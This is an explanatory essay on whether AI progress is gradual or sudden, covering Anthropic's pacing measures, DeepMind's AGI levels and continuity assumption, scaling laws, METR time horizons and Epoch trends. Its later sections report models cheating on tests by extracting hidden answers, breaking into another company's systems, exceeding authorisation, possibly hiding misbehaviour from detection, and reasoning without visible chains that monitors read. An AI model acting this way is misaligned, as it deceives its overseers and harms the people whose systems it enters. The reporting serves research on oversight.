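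Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its parameters, or weights, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

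Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from teams that make models more capable. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up.

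Under the measure most relevant to AGI, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

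He explained the purpose in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei considers recursive self-improvement (RSI) "a broad spectrum of activities", though people often treat it as something that either is or isn't happening. At one end, AI writes code for filtering data, as it has for years. At the other, which Altman calls pushing the button, each AI builds its successor with no person intervening or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this "full RSI" and that no company should do it. He therefore wants a principled way to "draw a line somewhere between these extremes".

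A fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. If each new model takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent to the time. If it takes a month, the wait adds nearly half, and if it takes a week, the wait triples the time. With a 14-day wait, a series in which each model helps to build the next can include at most 26 models a year. Under the proposed law, the limit would be between four and six. The wait therefore rules out a literal singularity, but it does not limit how large each step is.

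Lifland's group modelled the effects. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every incremental improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

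### Can a smooth curve have a stopping point?

Amodei can consistently believe in smooth progress and still want fixed lines. A line doesn't have to mark the exact point where danger begins. Drivers get gradually worse as they drink, but the law sets a blood alcohol limit because the police need a rule they can apply. Gradual progress even makes lines more useful, since developers can see one coming and prepare for it. Their value depends on whether developers set them early enough and stop when they reach them.

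The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks nobody knows where the danger begins. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow only to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised that figure to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations after self-improvement took off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

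Amodei's answer depends on being able to see the edge in time, and Anthropic itself has doubts about this. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because of experience with earlier models, which is reasoning based on the continuous view. But the report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, experience with earlier models would be falsely reassuring, and 14 days might be too short to discover the change.

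Lifland accepts waiting periods but doubts that capability thresholds are the right way to slow down. He prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei hopes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Both men can accept that AI progresses gradually, but they disagree about how much work is needed to reduce the risk before AI becomes dangerous.

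Competition creates a further strain, because a lab that thinks it must stay near the front can pause only briefly, however dangerous it believes further development to be. Amodei has long argued that a leading lab can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to win a race on safety, and that its safety standards would still be woefully inadequate if everyone adopted them.

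Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real delay from a normal gap between training runs. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit may be able to tell, but Anthropic still decides when to resume training.

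## Did Google DeepMind change its view of AGI?

Google DeepMind probably did not change its view. Its researchers have treated AGI as a matter of degree since at least 2023. Hassabis still talks about it as something that will arrive, and Legg talks about it in both ways.

### Levels instead of a finish line

In November 2023 a group that included Legg proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". Their paper, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), compared nine definitions of AGI and argued that a useful one should describe "the Path to AGI, not a Single Endpoint". The group based the scale on the levels of driving automation, which let people discuss partly automated cars without agreeing on what counts as a true self-driving car.

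The scale rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare its English writing only with that of people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
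| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
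| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

This grid classifies a system by how well it performs and on how many tasks, rather than as AGI or not AGI. Many older definitions of AGI describe different levels of the grid. Two researchers had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues put those researchers' definition at Level 1. Legg's own earlier definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Level 2. The definition in OpenAI's Charter fits Level 4. People could therefore disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI and still agree about what it could do.

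In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models, such as ChatGPT, were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A system's overall level is the highest one whose standard it meets on most tasks, so ChatGPT was at Level 1 (Emerging).

The grid makes arguments about AGI more precise but does not settle them, partly because it does not define "most". Suppose testers choose 100 tasks and a model matches the median skilled adult on 70 of them. The model is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if it means 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues declined to set a figure, though they expected it to be very high, and they did not choose the tasks either.

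"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but developers and users decide how much to allow. For example, a chess player can use a superhuman program only to review finished games. OpenAI's five-level scale, by contrast, treats acting as an agent as a step up in ability.

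Dividing AGI into levels does not imply that progress will be smooth. Morris and colleagues wrote that progress between levels might be "nonlinear", and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level especially quickly. Although they argued against treating AGI as a single endpoint, they singled out Competent AGI as more consequential than the levels below it, writing that it "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved".

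### A precise assumption about continuity

In April 2025, a month after OpenAI's safety essay, Shah and colleagues defined what they meant by continuity, which OpenAI had not done. They assumed that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power, data and research effort increase fairly gradually.

Google DeepMind called this continuity "approximate" because a model may still improve suddenly at one task, provided this does not happen too often. It should not go from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step, or improve suddenly at everything. A jump in one ability is less worrying because a complicated plan, such as a cyberattack, needs many abilities, and the model will still be limited by the ones that have not improved.

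The assumption doesn't cover how long this progress takes. Suppose that each tenfold increase in research effort makes AI one step more capable, and that each tenfold increase takes two years. If AI then starts doing the research and the same increase takes two months, the steps stay the same size but come 12 times as fast. A graph of capability against date would suddenly get steeper, even though a graph of capability against tenfold increases in effort would still be a straight line.

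Shah and colleagues accepted this consequence, writing that once AI can do AI research at an expert level, there is "a significant chance" of a "large discontinuous jump with respect to time". Google DeepMind's continuity assumption is therefore compatible with what most people would call a sudden takeoff.

To judge whether such a feedback loop could keep accelerating, they used a model from growth economics. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger.

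So the ratio λ/β matters in much the same way as Yudkowsky's k, with 1 as the dividing line. In the research that Shah and colleagues cite, the estimate for computer chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software, the median estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. These estimates neither rule out a runaway loop nor show that one is likely. The model overestimates speed by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by leaving out the chips that companies will keep buying.

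### How strong is the case for continuity?

Shah and colleagues begin by noting that large jumps in other technologies are rare once many people are working hard to improve them. They think this is because researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one solution can substitute for another, the lucky and unlucky projects tend to average out.

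They also found that broad measures of AI ability are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. In one study they cite, researchers forecast a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train it. But in another study, forecasts for broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in computing power were wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

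Models sometimes improve suddenly on single tasks, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. The two they describe, one involving GPT-3 and the other GPT-4, involved increases in training computation of roughly tenfold or more.

Some jumps also come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time. As its accuracy on each digit improves gradually to 90 and then 99 per cent, its score jumps to 35 and then 90 per cent.

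Shah and colleagues admit that this explanation is less reassuring than it looks. People usually care whether the whole answer is right, and a lock does not open if one digit of the combination is wrong. Researchers may also think of the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump.

A model can also improve without further training if somebody finds a better way to use it. Shah and colleagues worry that people outside a lab might discover such a method for a model already on sale, and so give users access to abilities that nobody has tested. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI explores unfamiliar environments and works out what to do, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

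Shah and colleagues found the most convincing argument for future jumps to be that some abilities may have thresholds. A model might need to reason coherently for a certain length of time before it can do many new things. They replied that other technologies also have thresholds, yet rarely progress in jumps. This reply is fair only if AI resembles those technologies in the relevant way, which is much of what the dispute is about. They called their evidence "relatively robust" but did not rule out a jump.

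### What would fail if the assumption were wrong?

Shah and colleagues postponed work on superintelligence, on AI that edits its own parameters, and on AI whose goals drift as it learns new concepts. They expected to see these dangers coming. This decision depends on continuity more than any other part of the plan, because if capabilities jumped, one of the dangers might arrive before anyone had started work on it.

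The lab also plans to forecast when models will gain dangerous abilities and to build safeguards beforehand. For example, it would strengthen its test environments before a model could copy its own parameters to outside computers. If abilities jumped suddenly, the lab might end up testing a model in an environment built for a much weaker one.

A large jump in capability would also make AI harder to supervise. When people cannot judge an AI's work unaided, Shah and colleagues want other AI systems to point out its flaws. They think this can work if the AI is moderately more capable than its overseer, but they do not rely on it for superintelligence. In the longer term, they expect each aligned generation of AI to help align the next, which would be much harder if the next were far more capable.

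Some protections, such as limits on who can use a model or what an AI agent may do, would still be useful even if nobody predicted the system's abilities. But the less predictable progress is, the larger the safety margins have to be, until adequate protection becomes "economically infeasible".

Even without sudden jumps in capabilities, progress could be too fast for the plan to work. Safety researchers would have to speed up along with other AI researchers. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help both groups about equally at first, because both need to run experiments and prepare data. They do not know whether this will last, and a misaligned AI might sabotage the safety research it is assigned.

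Google DeepMind's researchers also drew a more cautious lesson from continuity than OpenAI did. They agreed that releasing models is valuable because users find abilities that the developer missed. But they thought it unacceptable to "observe and mitigate" when the possible harm is severe enough. They pointed out that Manhattan Project scientists had to use calculations to rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, because they could not wait to learn this from a first attempt.

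### Hassabis still expects AGI to arrive

In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei appeared at Davos in a session called "The Day After AGI". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis expected the next few years to resemble earlier technological change, with new jobs replacing many of the old ones. But he said people would be in "uncharted territory" after AGI arrives.

He has long talked about AGI as a goal. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk he gave near San Francisco in August 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind, on ways of building AGI. His plan for the company was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. That plan makes AGI a milestone, but it does not show that he expected it to come suddenly.

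His definition of AGI requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and at Davos he also included robotics, which the 2023 grid leaves out. He thought AI might still need "one or two missing ingredients", above all the ability to come up with a new question or theory. Solving problems that other people have posed would not be enough, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not establish AGI by his definition.

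In February he proposed an "Einstein test". According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), developers would give an AI only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity, by itself. Nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed this test, so it sets a far higher bar than Competent AGI, which is measured against the median skilled adult. Still, a series of models could approach it gradually, with one explaining Brownian motion and a later one discovering relativity.

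The idea that AI is missing an essential ingredient is harder to reconcile with the continuity assumption, because AI's abilities might jump when somebody finds it, even if spending and computing power have grown smoothly. Shah and colleagues thought this unlikely, and new ideas in AI often work badly at first. But they wrote that if a new paradigm replaced the current one, they would have to rethink their approach from the beginning.

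Hassabis and Amodei also disagreed about whether AGI or self-improvement comes first. Amodei expected AI to become good at programming and research, and then speed up the development of better AI until it surpassed people at everything. Hassabis thought this could work in programming and mathematics, but said that in other fields "you may need AGI itself" to complete the loop. If he is right, AGI is an important threshold because some kinds of self-improvement cannot begin without it, but if Amodei is right, self-improvement may be well under way before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

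Hassabis's dates have changed much more than his definition. At Davos in January he said AGI was five to ten years away. The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news site, reports that by June he was saying three to five years. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The earliest date in his range moved from 2031 to late 2028 in nine months. But in January he also stood by an earlier estimate of a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade, so his view changed less than these ranges suggest.

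### Legg gives the grades dates

Legg has been more explicit than Hassabis in describing AGI as a matter of degree while still predicting when each degree will arrive. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he distinguished minimal from full AGI. He gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. He also described AI as uneven, with superhuman knowledge of languages and facts but weaknesses in reasoning, vision and continual learning.

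Other researchers at the lab write similarly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the 2023 levels and divides human cognition into abilities that researchers can test separately, but still calls AGI "this milestone".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), which Legg co-authored, places AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) on a "continuum of machine intelligence". According to the Chinese outlet AI Hanwuji, the paper defines AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI would have to outdo tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, in almost every field. Under the 2023 grid, a superintelligence had only to outperform every individual, so the standard is now considerably higher.

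Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 11.25. Ten more years at the rounded rate would bring a ten-billion-fold increase. They do not know how much more capable this would make AI. If each further gain needs exponentially more computing power, AI will improve at a steady rate, but if capability grows in proportion to computing power, it will improve exponentially.

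Google DeepMind researchers concluded that AGI might not bring "a single transformative step change" after all, because AI progress might keep accelerating once AGI arrived, which would bring a series of transformations across science and technology. This sounds like Altman's gentle singularity, but their reasoning was different.

By September 2026, Hassabis had become Google DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That month he, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Current AI still fails at some basic tasks, but the three expect those gaps to close "soon".

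This definition helps explain how the lab can use a graded measure and a milestone together, because researchers can watch the gaps close one at a time and still say when the last has closed. OpenAI's founders had also expected a recognisable moment, but OpenAI later said it had abandoned a discontinuous view of AGI. Hassabis and Legg describe no such change of view in these statements, and the lab's papers from 2023 to 2026 use both graded and milestone language throughout.

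The same month, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. According to Constantin, Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved, rather than asking which level Huang and Brockman meant.

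## Does the record of AI progress support the continuous view?

The earliest good evidence for steady progress came from OpenAI, where Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020. They trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. Loss fell as a power law as the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computing power increased, as long as the other two weren't limiting the model.

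In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power used efficiently. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11 per cent, whether the model starts out small or large. Ten times the parameters lowers it by 16 per cent, and ten times the data by 20 per cent. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

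These loss curves are among the most continuous trends in AI, but people buy models for what they can do. A lab can accurately forecast the loss of its next model and still not know whether that model will be able to break into a computer.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GPT-3's loss improved smoothly with size but its three-digit addition did not. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by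 extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases involved two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, its scores improved gradually. They also made image models appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

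The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish about 1 per cent of attempts, because 0.8^20 is 0.012. At 95 per cent accuracy per step it will finish 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it will finish 82 per cent.

This explains much of the jump in accuracy, but not all of it. If GPT-3 gets each digit of a three-digit sum right or wrong independently, its accuracy per digit was at most 22 per cent in the small versions, 43 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter version and 93 per cent in the largest. That rise is less abrupt than the one from 1 to 80 per cent for whole sums, but the last step is still large for a 13-fold increase in size.

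The same arithmetic shows how steady improvement can produce exponential growth. If a model is equally likely to make a mistake at each step of a task, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete in half of its attempts. That length is about 7 steps at 90 per cent accuracy per step, 14 at 95 per cent and 27 at 97.5 per cent.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR estimates how long a software task AI agents can complete. It paid skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and recorded how long they took. It then has an agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about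 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In its first paper on the subject, from March 2025, METR found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

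Since then the exponential has become steeper. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but found that progress had sped up without any very large jumps. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the historical rate.

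A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, shows how such a change can make even a careful extrapolation too low. In January 2026 the record time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A work week is roughly her 80th percentile, so the long-run trend was too low by at least one doubling, or about seven months of progress at the old pace, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

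The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

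Models that cheat on tests make the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to well over a year of progress on the current trend. METR did not consider any of the three robust. Its staff also warned in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

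Tasks also don't get harder in proportion to the time they take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to leap through the first range and then slow down.

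### A bend in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among earlier kinds of model, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer.

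The table compares some record-setting models with both trends. For the last three models, the old trend extends Epoch's line past its end in February 2025.

| Model | Released | Score | Old trend | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 142.9 | 160.1 |
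| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 162.0 |

Progress looks very regular on the new trend. Every record-setting model was within about two months of the line, but Epoch fitted the line to those same models, so the close match is weaker evidence of regularity than it seems.

When o1-mini came out, it was about eight months ahead of the old trend, which was still within the range that Epoch's method gives for the next model. The trend broke three months later with o1, which was 16 months ahead and well outside that range. By June 2026 the gap had grown to almost three years. Extending the old trend would have put a score like Claude Fable 5's in the spring of 2029.

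The cause of the bend is less clear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and found a similar speed-up of 40 per cent in METR's horizons that October. It estimated that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, although Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI has also tried seven trend shapes, some with a break and some that curve upwards steadily. With so few record-setting models, it's hard to tell a sharp bend from a gradual one. Index points also have no natural size, so a change in the tests could look like a change in AI.

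### How big is a jump?

In April 2020, AI Impacts reported its main findings from a study of jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. Ten events caused jumps of more than a hundred years in at least one trend. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power for a given weight. AI Impacts also found 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the largest jumps, but AI Impacts had chosen many of the trends because it expected to find jumps in them, so the share for technology in general is probably much lower.

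By this measure, o1's jump of 16 months is unremarkable. But in a field that moves as fast as AI, an improvement has to be very large to count as a ten-year jump. At 14 points a year, it would have to be 140 points, whereas the total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 is 36. If a lab had made all of that progress in a single day, AI Impacts would have recorded a jump of about two and a half years. AI could therefore surprise everyone repeatedly without producing a discontinuity of the size that AI Impacts found to be rare.

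### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

In April 2026 Anthropic described the hacking skills of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "a leap". Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the claim against public evidence by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

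Whether this was a jump depends on which claim about continuity one is testing. Mythos Preview departed from the trend, since even the bottom of the interval is above zero, but it would need to be 17 times further ahead to be ten years ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calling the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

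Seven months matters a lot to anyone who cares about calendar time. A company that had followed the trend would have expected this level of skill in November, but it arrived in April, leaving that much less time to find and fix flaws.

If ability is a matter of degree, Mythos Preview crossed no particular threshold. Epoch AI explains that the model had two versions, an early one from partway through development and a much stronger one that went to Anthropic's partners. Some people who denied there had been a leap had seen results only for the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. So the model's skill seems to have grown during development. But in Anthropic's own tests, earlier models could rarely write exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, and Mythos Preview often could. That is close to the kind of step from failing at a task to doing it reliably that Google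 DeepMind assumes will be rare.

The effects were more abrupt than the gain in skill. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above. Yet Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The spike may therefore be due as much to a sudden decision to search for flaws as to a sudden gain in ability. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who was undecided about the hype, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs do not rule out "huge jumps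 in practical impact".

### What smooth averages cannot show

An average can rise steadily while one of its parts jumps. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, so it matters how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers made a median forecast that models would manage 7-minute tasks this way by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they report that Astra probably manages 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because their tests are nearly too easy for the model, but it is years ahead of the forecast. Such a jump would barely change Epoch's index, though it bears directly on whether people can supervise the model.

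An average can also rise while some abilities do not improve. For its November update, METR gave models tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the resulting designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Labs can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but choosing a research direction is harder to train this way.

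Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated how long a task AI can do with 80 per cent reliability. Extrapolating from Epoch's index to METR's horizons gave him 26.7 hours for the best public models on 1 September. He estimated from OpenAI's internal data that the real figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times lower. The real figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation implied.

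This comparison is probably too harsh. Researchers may give an agent impossible tasks, or harder ones as it improves, and either would hold down its success rate. But even if Naam is wrong by a factor of ten, a smooth trend in test scores is a poor guide to when the same ability will show up in people's work. It may also show up quickly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) notes that METR's results suggest models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding in a few years. Someone whose job consists mainly of that task could see it change rapidly even if average performance across all tasks improves gradually.

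The most important thing that capability trends omit is behaviour. No such trend would have predicted that OpenAI models under test would break into another company's systems in July 2026, a kind of failure that Altman has called grave. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly below Epoch's trend line when it was released that month, yet it had set METR's record for cheating. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good news if the test is sound, but it means that a dangerous tendency went from common to absent between one model and the next, and it could presumably return just as fast.

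METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall from 48 per cent to zero could therefore mean that a model has stopped misbehaving or that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Could AI-run research bend the trend again?

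AI may already have sped up AI progress. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase in speed. The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

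To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it themselves. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If progress really doubled, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning:

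1. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter about equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, the researchers' output must grow by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
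3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, though she considers it very uncertain and people are not good judges of their own productivity. The calculation also helps explain why staff can feel that everything has changed when the trend has only become steeper.

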